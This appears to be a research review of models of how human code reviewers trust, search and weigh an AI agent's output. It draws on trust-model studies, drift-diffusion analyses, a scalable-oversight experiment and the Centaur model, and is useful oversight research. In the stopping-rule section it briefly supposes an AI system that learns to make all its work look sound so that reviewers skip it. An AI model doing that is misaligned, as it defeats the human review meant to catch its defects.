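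The match in reliability ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. People's average ratings varied by only eight points across conditions. The model's predictions were off by 2.8 points on average, but a constant guess of 78% would have been off by only 3.3. The researchers had also used the same human data to develop the model, so it wasn't predicting new behaviour. It did match the ratings with default parameters rather than ones tuned to fit, which still counts in its favour.

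The researchers then ran simulations in which they changed the reliability of the assistant or the commander. In one, the assistant failed on an extra 7% of trials, spread at random. In others, they put the same number of extra failures in the first or middle third of the trials. They also made the assistant more reliable early on, or the commander less reliable.

| Change in reliability | Chose the commander: age only | Number only | Both cues |
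|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Assistant worse at random times | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Assistant worse early | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Assistant better early | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander worse early | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Extra failures in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones, so the early failures mattered because of their timing rather than their concentration. Lebiere and colleagues attribute this to the lack of established trust at the start. Avoidance probably prolongs the effect, because someone who turns to the commander sees no new successes from the assistant. A code reviewer can't avoid the agent in this way because the next change arrives regardless, so an early failure should matter less than it did in the drone task. The effect on stated reliability is unclear, because the paper's text reports that early failures lowered the estimates, but its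 table lists them at 81–83%, slightly above the originals.

Human data exist only for the version with unchanged reliability. The model predicts the effects of early, middle and random changes, and also predicts that practice with both cues improves later choices with only one. The researchers propose to test these predictions on people.

### Simpler models of reliance

Modelling how experience shapes reliance may not require remembered cases. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) used ACT-R without its memory for past events. Sixty students steered a simulated drill and earned a bonus for noticing when a cart in a hidden window was full. An alarm with one of four combinations of hit rate and false alarm rate helped them. In the model, finding a full cart rewarded the action that had led to the check, either waiting for the alarm or looking unprompted,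 and made that action more likely next time.

The students answered about 97% of alarms however many were false, and looked unprompted about equally often however many full carts the alarm missed. The model's averages matched how often students responded to alarms (R² = 0.98) more closely than how often they looked unprompted (R² = 0.79). A model can easily reach these figures when it has only four conditions to fit. Still, the result shows that a habit learned from rewards can look much like a judgement based on memory. The students also lost little by checking a false alarm, which may be why they never learned to ignore alarms.

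A hidden Markov model takes a different approach. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few trust states that nobody can observe directly. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used three states, which turned out to correspond to low, medium and high reliance. The model estimates two sets of probabilities:

P(trust state now | previous state, present task, last outcome)

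P(accept the advice | trust state now, present task, last outcome).

A third component estimates the starting state from the first task and the person's characteristics, such as age and familiarity with AI. Li and colleagues recruited 245 people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person did 20 tasks with advice from an AI system and learned the correct answer after each one. The AI system was right on exactly 15 of the 20 tasks.

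The researchers trained the hidden Markov model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until they had tested everyone. It predicted individual decisions better than several machine-learning methods. It also outperformed a cost-benefit model in which people weigh the AI's past accuracy, with recent results counting more. This comparison is relevant because the cost-benefit model is related to instance-based learning, though it doesn't include how similar the past cases are. Another model, which adjusts trust up or down after each outcome, sometimes matched the hidden Markov model for the whole group but was clearly worse for individuals.

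Knowing the last outcome improved the predictions more than knowing the details of the task did. People in the high-trust state were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. When the penalty for wrong answers was larger, people moved between states less often. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses a similar model with two trust states for a person supervising a robot, in which task difficulty affects how trust changes.

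A latent-strategy model instead tries to infer the rule a person is following, such as "accept whatever the AI recommends unless I am sure it is wrong". The difficulty is that an approval looks the same whether the reviewer deferred to the AI or simply failed to see the fault. If the team knows how reviewers judge similar work without the AI's recommendation, it can separate the two:

a = u + (1 − u) × r,

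where u is the share of faulty outputs that reviewers accept without the recommendation, a is the share they accept with it, and r is how often the recommendation changes their mind. If u is 40% and a is 70% (illustrative figures), r is 50%. Reviewers would have missed most of these faults anyway, so hiding the recommendation would prevent fewer than half the misses.

Of the three approaches, the hidden Markov model has the best evidence for predicting the next decision of someone who gets immediate feedback, since Li's team tested it on new people. But it compresses the past into the current state, so it predicts that two reviewers in the high-trust state will respond identically to a failure, even if one has seen ten successes and the other a thousand. An instance-based learning model can predict different responses from them, and can also predict that a failure in database code will most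 affect how reviewers handle later database changes. A latent-strategy model is best at showing how much of the miss rate comes from deference, but a fixed strategy can't explain changes over time. Li's team did not compare the hidden Markov model with an instance-based one, so it remains unclear which would predict the same data better.

According to *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), purely statistical predictors adapt easily to different kinds of AI assistance but make it hard to identify the mental processes behind people's decisions.

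### Advisers that are consistently wrong

If people learn from experience, they should soon stop following an adviser that is always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on science and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

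| Experiment | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | Unsure | 95% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Unsure | 90% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | Confident and correct | 67% | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | Confident and correct | 38% | 48% |

The track record mattered a great deal when feedback followed each discussion, but made no detectable difference when there was no feedback, where the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not, so differences between groups of volunteers are unlikely to explain the result.

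Instance-based learning accounts for the broad pattern. In this theory, people learn from remembered outcomes, which feedback supplies. The theory also fits an exploratory result in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021). Trust grew as people saw an AI system perform accurately, but fell on the task after one in which its advice had misled them.

The 61% is harder to explain. Even if a participant arrived with memories of 100 successes with AI, all from just before the experiment, the model with default parameters and a separate memory for each case would put the adviser's reliability at about 35% after four failures in a row. On a question with two answers, an unsure participant should then choose the one the adviser argues against, but most participants chose the one it argued for. A model that merged the 100 successes into one memory would predict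 continued trust, but it would be hard to reconcile with the finding that feedback made a difference.

The arguments seem to account for much of the gap. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25% switched if earlier hints had always been right and 6% if they had always been wrong, compared with 67% and 21% for conversations. Jones and colleagues found no reliable sign that the track record mattered more in conversation than with hints, so the effects of the record and the argument may simply add together. A model of how people remember past outcomes can represent the track record, but predicting how far a fluent argument moves someone requires a model of how that person weighs evidence.

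A fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer language model, with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Among those advised by the language model, 90% switched if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. If reliance depended only on outcomes, similar records should have had similar effects for both kinds of adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers often explained even correct answers badly, and that this cancelled the benefit of being right.

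People also started out trusting the adviser. The first time they disagreed with it, before it had any record, 83% of participants in the fourth experiment sided with the language model and 50% with the human adviser. An instance-based model can reproduce this only if the modeller supplies the right starting memories. A reviewer's starting memories would presumably come from years of using other AI products, and they need as much care as the model's parameters.

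The participants were students or online workers who were not paid for correct answers, so reviewers with more at stake might be harder to persuade.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Current AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. Failures on easy tasks might damage trust more because they are more surprising. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram.

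Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, which was not a reliable difference. In an exploratory analysis, easy errors lowered bids more than hard ones did among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only after five errors.

Instance-based learning predicts the effect of the number of errors and is consistent with the finding that difficulty had no effect. The model gives no extra weight to a surprising failure. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, a difference that averaging bids over all diagrams would hide. Analysing bids for the simplest and most complex diagrams separately would therefore be a better test.

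The size of the reaction fits less well. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as they had just seen, the chance to use it was worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Part of the gap may reflect participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the descriptions themselves. Anthis and colleagues also told them the tool's error rate before the bidding, so they needed to rely less on memory than a reviewer would.

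### When reviewers never learn what they missed

The equations require an outcome for every stored case, but code reviewers seldom find out promptly about errors they missed, so the modeller has to decide what outcome the reviewer records.

Reviewers may count an approval that draws no complaint as a success. In the running example, a reviewer who catches three of the day's four defects remembers three failures in 200 changes, whereas a reviewer who catches only one remembers one failure and so sees the agent as failing a third as often. Reviewers who check less would then remember fewer failures and check even less. This could explain the rising approvals that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub.

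Alternatively, the reviewer may store nothing until the result is known. Reliance would then stay near its starting level, whether the agent was good or bad. Jones's second experiment fits this better, because without feedback, reliance did not reliably rise or fall over the five discussions. But reliance was already so high that it had little room to rise, and five discussions are very few compared with months of review.

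Without feedback, people may not learn to distrust an adviser even when they notice its errors. In the third experiment, participants without feedback often resisted false claims during the first four discussions. When they disagreed with the adviser, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet those who had met only false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth discussion. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If reviewers behave the same way, they may not store a defect they flag in memory as a failure until someone confirms it.

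Models based on trust states have the same problem. Li's participants received the correct answer after every task, and the researchers warn that their model may not apply where people get no immediate feedback. In Zuniga's experiment, the students weren't told when the alarm had missed a full cart, and they did not adjust to its misses.

Planted errors can supply the missing outcomes, but they may also distort what reviewers learn. If a team plants eight errors a day and reveals each result, most of the failures in the reviewer's memory will be ones the agent never made. The model then predicts that the reviewer will check the agent's work as though the agent were much less reliable than it is. Telling the reviewer which errors were planted might correct that impression, but it might also lead the reviewer to store them as a different kind of case. Partial matching would then weaken their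 effect on how carefully the reviewer reads ordinary changes.

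## Modelling how a reviewer searches for and weighs evidence

A reviewer who opens a long code change has to find evidence of a defect before weighing it, so they can miss the defect by stopping the search too soon or by misjudging what they have found. Both happened in Dissanayake's experiment with programmers. A model of reliance predicts what a reviewer expects from a change, but predicting these misses also requires a model of how the reviewer searches the change and weighs the evidence.

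### Evidence accumulation

The drift-diffusion model, the best-known evidence accumulation model, keeps a running total of noisy evidence. The total rises when the evidence suggests the change is sound and falls when it suggests a fault. The reviewer accepts the change if the total reaches an upper boundary and flags it if the total reaches a lower one.

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the evidence total moves towards the right verdict, so it is high when the evidence is clear. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries and measures the reviewer's caution. The starting point, z, is where the total begins, and reflects any leaning towards one verdict before the reviewer has read anything. Non-decision time is the time spent on everything else, such as opening the file and clicking a button.

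Put the lower boundary at 0 and the upper one at a, and choose units in which the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one minute. Then

miss rate = (e^(2vz) − 1) / (e^(2va) − 1)

false alarm rate = (e^(−2vz) − e^(−2va)) / (1 − e^(−2va)).

The table compares four invented reviewers and leaves out non-decision time. The neutral reviewer has v = 1, a = 3 and z = 1.5, which is halfway between the boundaries.

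| Illustrative reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Average time to accept | Average time to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 5% | 1.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Leans towards accepting (z = 2.2) | 20% | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| In a hurry (a = 1.4, z = 0.7) | 20% | 20% | 0.4 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| Has weaker evidence (v = 0.46) | 20% | 20% | 1.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The last two reviewers have identical error rates, so they are indistinguishable under signal detection theory, but one takes 25 seconds and the other nearly two minutes. The reviewer who leans towards accepting accepts quickly and flags slowly, so they take less time when they miss an error than when they catch one. Dissanayake's participants also spent less time on tasks where they left the hidden defect in place, though the time needed for repairs may explain part of the difference.

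The starting point can also be read as the reviewer's prior belief that the change is sound. The log odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50% and rises as p does. In this model, each unit of evidence adds 2v to the log odds that the change is sound. The leaning reviewer starts 0.7 units above the midpoint, which corresponds to log odds of 1.4, or a prior belief of 80%. Each boundary is 1.5 units from the midpoint, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the verdict.

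In the running example, 2% of changes are defective, so a reviewer who knows this rate is already 98% sure that each change is correct before opening it. If being 95% sure is enough for them to accept a change, they will approve all 200 without reading them.

*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) summarises how experimenters change each quantity. Stressing speed over accuracy lowers the boundaries. Making one answer more common, or penalising one error more heavily, shifts the bias between the two answers. Making the two kinds of item easier to tell apart raises the drift rate. A quota of 200 changes a day puts pressure on speed, so it should lower a reviewer's boundaries. However, the models were built for fast choices, and applying them to minutes of reading is an extrapolation.

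Strickland and colleagues also warn that a manipulation rarely affects only one quantity. In *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making*, cues about the likely answer changed both the drift rate and the starting point in the best-fitting model. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* attributes a large shift in criterion, from −0.13 to 0.73, to a change in how people accumulated evidence. A modeller should therefore let a prior belief that the AI is right affect both the starting point and the drift rate, and use response times to distinguish the two effects.

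### How advice from an AI changes the decision

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, fitted an accumulation model to the decisions of people checking advice. In the first of two experiments, 46 people saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was fractured, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice supposedly came from an AI system or from other participants, and it was right about 65% of the time. In the second experiment, with another 46 people, the human advice supposedly came from radiologists.

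Participants in the first experiment agreed with 26% of the wrong advice. They answered 90 milliseconds more slowly when the advice came from the AI, and the delay in the second experiment was 47 milliseconds. The researchers used a race model, in which "agree" and "disagree" each collect evidence separately and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. A slightly higher threshold for AI advice best explained the delay. Evidence accumulated equally fast for both sources. Participants also had a head start towards agreeing, whatever the source, and this was 5 to 30 times larger than the increase in threshold for AI advice.

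Some of the apparent head start may reflect what people saw in the image. The head start should be the same whether the advice is right or wrong, because nobody knows which it is before looking at the X-ray. But in the first experiment, when the AI was wrong, the estimated distance to the threshold was much shorter for agreeing than for disagreeing (2.84 against 4.57). When the AI was right, the two distances were about equal (3.90 against 3.83). In the second experiment, "disagree" was closer when the AI was right. Van Maanen and colleagues point out that thresholds are hard to estimate when people make few errors, as they did with correct advice.

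*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) hypothesises that, in a drift-diffusion model, fluent AI output moves the starting point so far that people accept it quickly without checking. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) seems to count against this. In that study, 102 students at a Colombian university used a slider to indicate whether they would rather consult an AI system or a person in each of 30 hypothetical situations.

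The drift rate averaged −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social questions, where negative values favour the AI and positive values favour the person. The starting point was 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that context changes how people accumulate evidence about whom to trust, and that initial bias has little effect.

Their model could hardly have shown otherwise, because it let the drift rate and boundary differ between situations but used a single starting point for all of them. It therefore couldn't detect a starting bias towards AI on factual questions and towards people on social ones. The AI was always on the left of the screen, so any bias towards AI can't be separated from a preference for one side. Drift rates did correlate with slider positions (0.74 on average within a person), but those drift rates came from choices made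 with the same slider. Most importantly for reviewer models, the students were choosing whom to ask and had no answer to check.

### When to stop looking

The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives steadily. In a long code change, nothing may look wrong until the reviewer reaches the faulty line, so the search needs its own rule. A sensible reviewer stops when the expected gain from another minute falls below its cost. Let p be the probability that the change is faulty, r the rate at which reading exposes a fault if there is one, C the cost of a miss and k the cost of a minute. The reviewer keeps reading while

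p × r × C > k.

Every minute that turns up nothing makes a fault less likely. If the reviewer started with a probability of p₀, then after t minutes

p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × e^(−rt).

Suppose r is 0.2 per minute and a missed defect takes two eight-hour days, or 960 minutes, to repair. If a minute of repair counts the same as a minute of review, the reviewer should stop once p falls to about 0.5%. How long that takes depends on how the change looks at first glance.

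| First impression (illustrative) | Initial probability of a fault | Reading time | Share of defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy, with a vague summary | 10% | 15.3 minutes | 5% |
| Ordinary | 2% | 6.8 minutes | 26% |
| Tidy, with all tests passing | 0.5% | None | 100% |

This reviewer is never tired or biased, and the rule minimises the total time lost to reading and repairs. The reviewer still misses a quarter of the defects in ordinary changes and every defect in changes that look sound. The time saved justifies these misses if appearances predict faults. If an AI system has learned to make all its work look sound, the 0.5% figure is too low, and the reviewer will skip changes that are worth reading.

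A quota makes the reviewer stop earlier. If all 200 changes look ordinary and each gets 2.4 minutes, the reviewer misses 62% of the defects. At that point, another minute on a change would save about 2.4 minutes of repairs, so the company would gain by paying for more review time. But the reviewer may have little incentive to use that time. If they bear only a tenth of the loss from a miss, reading even an ordinary change isn't worthwhile for them.

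A team could estimate r from how long reviewers take to flag planted errors. It would probably need a separate value for each kind of defect, since a reviewer who quickly spots a misspelt variable may never notice an omitted requirement.

### Unequal weighting of evidence

Confirmation bias affects what a reviewer does with the evidence the search turns up. A simple model gives supporting and contrary evidence different weights:

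final log odds = prior log odds + w₁ × (supporting evidence) − w₂ × (contrary evidence).

An unbiased reviewer has both weights equal to 1. Someone with confirmation bias who starts out believing the AI has a w₂ below w₁.

As an illustration, suppose a person is checking an answer from an AI system that is right 75% of the time, so the prior log odds are 1.1. They find three details that support the answer, each of which adds 0.5 to the log odds, and one contradiction that subtracts 3 because it is about 20 times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong. If the person gives all the evidence its full weight, the total is 1.1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.4, which is a 40% chance that the answer is right, and they reject it. If they give the contradiction only a third of its proper weight, the total is 1.1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.6. Their confidence rises to 83%, and they accept the answer even though they found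 the contradiction.

A reviewer can start out trusting the AI without being biased, as long as that prior trust is counted only once. It becomes a bias when it also changes how much weight the reviewer gives to later evidence. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* separates these two effects with a drift-diffusion model of people judging the direction of motion. After a confident first decision, participants started the next accumulation of evidence closer to that answer, which may be a reasonable use of what they had already seen. They also accumulated evidence for that answer faster than evidence against it, and this effect was larger.

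Automated advice can have a similar effect. Strickland and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged whether two aircraft were on conflicting paths. When an automated aid was no more reliable than the participants, it mainly made them accumulate evidence against its recommendation more slowly. When the aid was more reliable than they were, they also counted its advice itself as evidence.

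People can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI system's predictions. They underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own evidence, although both may have been based on the same shadow on the scan. A modeller should therefore estimate the weights from data instead of assuming that reviewers defer to the AI.

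### Checking answers with online research

*Confirmation bias* (Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, AAAI 2026) contains the most direct evidence on how people check answers they can't judge from their own knowledge. It begins by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

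Recchia and colleagues found that on a test of factual knowledge, conversations with the model that ended in a wrong answer were longer, averaging 5.6 human turns compared with 4.5 for those that ended in a correct one. Accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full.

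A reviewer who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest adds less accuracy as the model improves. For example, if the reviewer reliably knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 70% right whether or not the reviewer knows them, the pair scores 76%, which is 6 points more than the model alone. If the model instead gets 98% right, the pair scores 98.4%, a gain of only 0.4 points, and neither the reviewer nor the model can detect the remaining errors.

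In a preliminary experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* adds that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong. It also examines 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model simply switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, combined information from several lines of questioning, or did both. Looking for contradictions would fail if the model's errors were consistent.

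In the main experiment, participants had more time and an independent source of evidence. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and revised their probabilities again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

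| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| Participants with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Participants with GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without any AI | 73% |

The difference between the two main groups could easily be due to chance. Together they spent about 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Scores varied much more among the ten people without AI help. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main groups, but two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled everyone's scores towards GPT-4's own.

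Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong. In drift-diffusion terms, the evidence from wrong answers moved them, on average, towards the wrong boundary. They moved less far towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some sensitivity to errors. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

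Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation bias and suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Many true details support a wrong answer just as well as a right one, so finding them should not raise confidence. But the participant's remark also fits someone who weighs evidence fairly but overestimates how often their search would expose a wrong answer. Suppose this person believes that 20 minutes of research would turn up a contradiction for 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Given that belief, finding none should raise their confidence from 75% to 87%. If the research would in fact expose only 20% of wrong answers, their confidence should rise to just 77%.

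That second explanation is plausible because the research questions were poor. Subject experts judged that only 39% of them, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. To separate the explanations, researchers could give everyone the same evidence against the AI's answer and vary whether they had already seen that answer. If people who had seen it changed their beliefs less, measured in log odds, unequal weighting would be the better explanation.

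Offering more money and time did not solve the problem. The 39 participants in the second wave could earn $15 for each correct answer and could research for more than 20 minutes, but few used the extra time. The stopping rule suggests that they stopped because continuing paid too little. If another 20 minutes raised the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points (an illustrative figure), it would earn the participant an average of 75 cents. Moving on to the next question paid far more, because each question carried a flat fee of $17.50.

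The researchers say their results apply to the simple methods they tested and "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They did not test debates with several turns, and every question had only two answers. The bias may also be weaker when judges are experts or answers are easier to check.

### When the reviewer can already see the error

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers hardly had to search for evidence. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and was asked what grade it deserved. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and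 the proposed one was too lenient. The experiment also randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an AI system.

They measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points off.

| Proposed grade | Average error, colleague's grade | Average error, AI's grade | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
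| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's made teachers' errors 22% larger, after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. But the errors were large under both labels. If each teacher's grade is a weighted average of the proposed grade and the fair one, teachers gave the harsh grade an average weight of 46% when it was labelled as a colleague's and 53% when it was labelled as an AI's. These averages could also arise if about half the teachers left the grade alone and the rest corrected it fully.

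The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap.

Their explanation for the main result is that a harsh AI seems competent. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and ratings of its responsibility account for 47%. The researchers estimated these shares separately, so they can't be added. The explanation is much less secure than the result for harsh grades. Teachers gave the ratings after choosing a grade, and may have adjusted them to justify it. The paper is also inconsistent about perceived ability, which the explanation depends on. It says that the AI label raised perceived ability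 in the harsh case, but also that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases.

Goulas and colleagues say that their checklist isolates deference to the source, and that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could increase or reduce deference in real grading. A reviewer model with a single fixed leaning towards the AI would predict the same effect for harsh and lenient errors. A combined analysis found that the effects differed, although the interval for lenient grades includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

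This difference would matter for a reviewer checking an AI system's ratings of code, because accepting an overly harsh rating blocks sound code, while accepting an overly lenient one lets a defect through. If programmers behave like these teachers, labelling the ratings as AI-generated would mainly make them block more sound code.

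## Using language models as stand-ins for human reviewers

The models of search and evidence require an estimate of how quickly reading exposes each fault, which they cannot derive from the code. A language model can read the same contract or code change as the reviewer, so it could in principle forecast the reviewer's verdict from the text.

Researchers make such stand-ins in two ways. They can prompt a general model with a description of the task and the person ("a programmer near the end of a long shift") and ask for that person's verdict, or they can fine-tune a model by training it further on records of human choices. Both methods can give probabilities as well as verdicts, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the text stops just before the reviewer's decision, researchers can compare the probabilities of "accept" and "flag".

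### Centaur and its training data

The best-known fine-tuned stand-in is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text to make Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what they saw, what they chose and any feedback. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, such as choosing between gambles.

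The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and added small trainable matrices called low-rank adapters. If a layer of the model multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ has only eight columns, L₂ has only eight rows, and α scales the correction. The added parameters amount to 0.15% of the original model's. Training adjusted them to raise the probability of the choices people had made, and ignored how well the model predicted the rest of the text. It took about five days on one graphics processor.

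The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a planning task with magic carpets. Another was a gambling task with three options, while the closest task in the training data had two. The researchers scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The table converts those averages back into typical probabilities (geometric means).

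| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

Centaur predicted new people's behavior better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment, but each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts such models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each person separately.

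The result with three options weakens the case for cognitive models. Their supposed advantage is that they still work when the task changes, but this one did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

People also tended to respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions were more uncertain, meaning that they spread probability more evenly over the options. A regression using this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. Both figures include differences that the regression fitted separately for groups in the data, so the models' own contributions are smaller.

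### Does Centaur use the task or just the earlier choices?

People's successive choices are related, so a model can predict the next choice from earlier ones without using any information about the task. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task information from the record of earlier choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no task information, but on other tasks it did worse than them when the earlier choices were missing.

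Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, edited the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had best predicted people's behavior. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. But it predicted best with the original text, so the task did affect its predictions, and they say their results don't rule out the general approach.

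The misleading order is a weaker test than it looks, because the text still contained people's earlier choices, which plainly did not follow the order. Centaur had to predict what people did, so a good predictor would have learned to disregard the order. The result with choices alone is more worrying for a reviewer model. In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, the reviewer approves 187 of 200 changes. A stand-in that ignored the code and always gave approval a probability of 93.5% would have a typical probability of 79%, but it could not identify which defects the reviewer will miss. A team can check for this by deleting the code from the stand-in's input. If the forecasts barely get worse, the stand-in is mostly relying on the reviewer's habits.

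### Simulating a person from the start

Predicting someone's next choice from their real earlier choices is easier than simulating the whole session. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the rates swap after 50 choices. A model that repeats the person's previous choice predicts most of their choices correctly. When the model runs on its own earlier choices instead, it mostly sticks with the first option and never adapts to the swap.

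Centaur showed a similar pattern. It predicted the choices in this task better than Llama did, although those choices came from a simple learning model rather than from people. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices, it responded weakly to the swap, and some simulated participants never switched. Llama behaved more like the learning model.

The two teams disagree about a second gambling task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option and found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. They also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task from outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning.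 Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

Predicting a reviewer's next verdict from the verdicts they gave that morning needs only the easier kind of prediction. Simulating how a reviewer would handle a queue of 300 changes, when nobody has worked through such a queue, needs the harder kind. A proposal to use a model trained on Psych-101 as the judge in AI debates also needs the harder kind.

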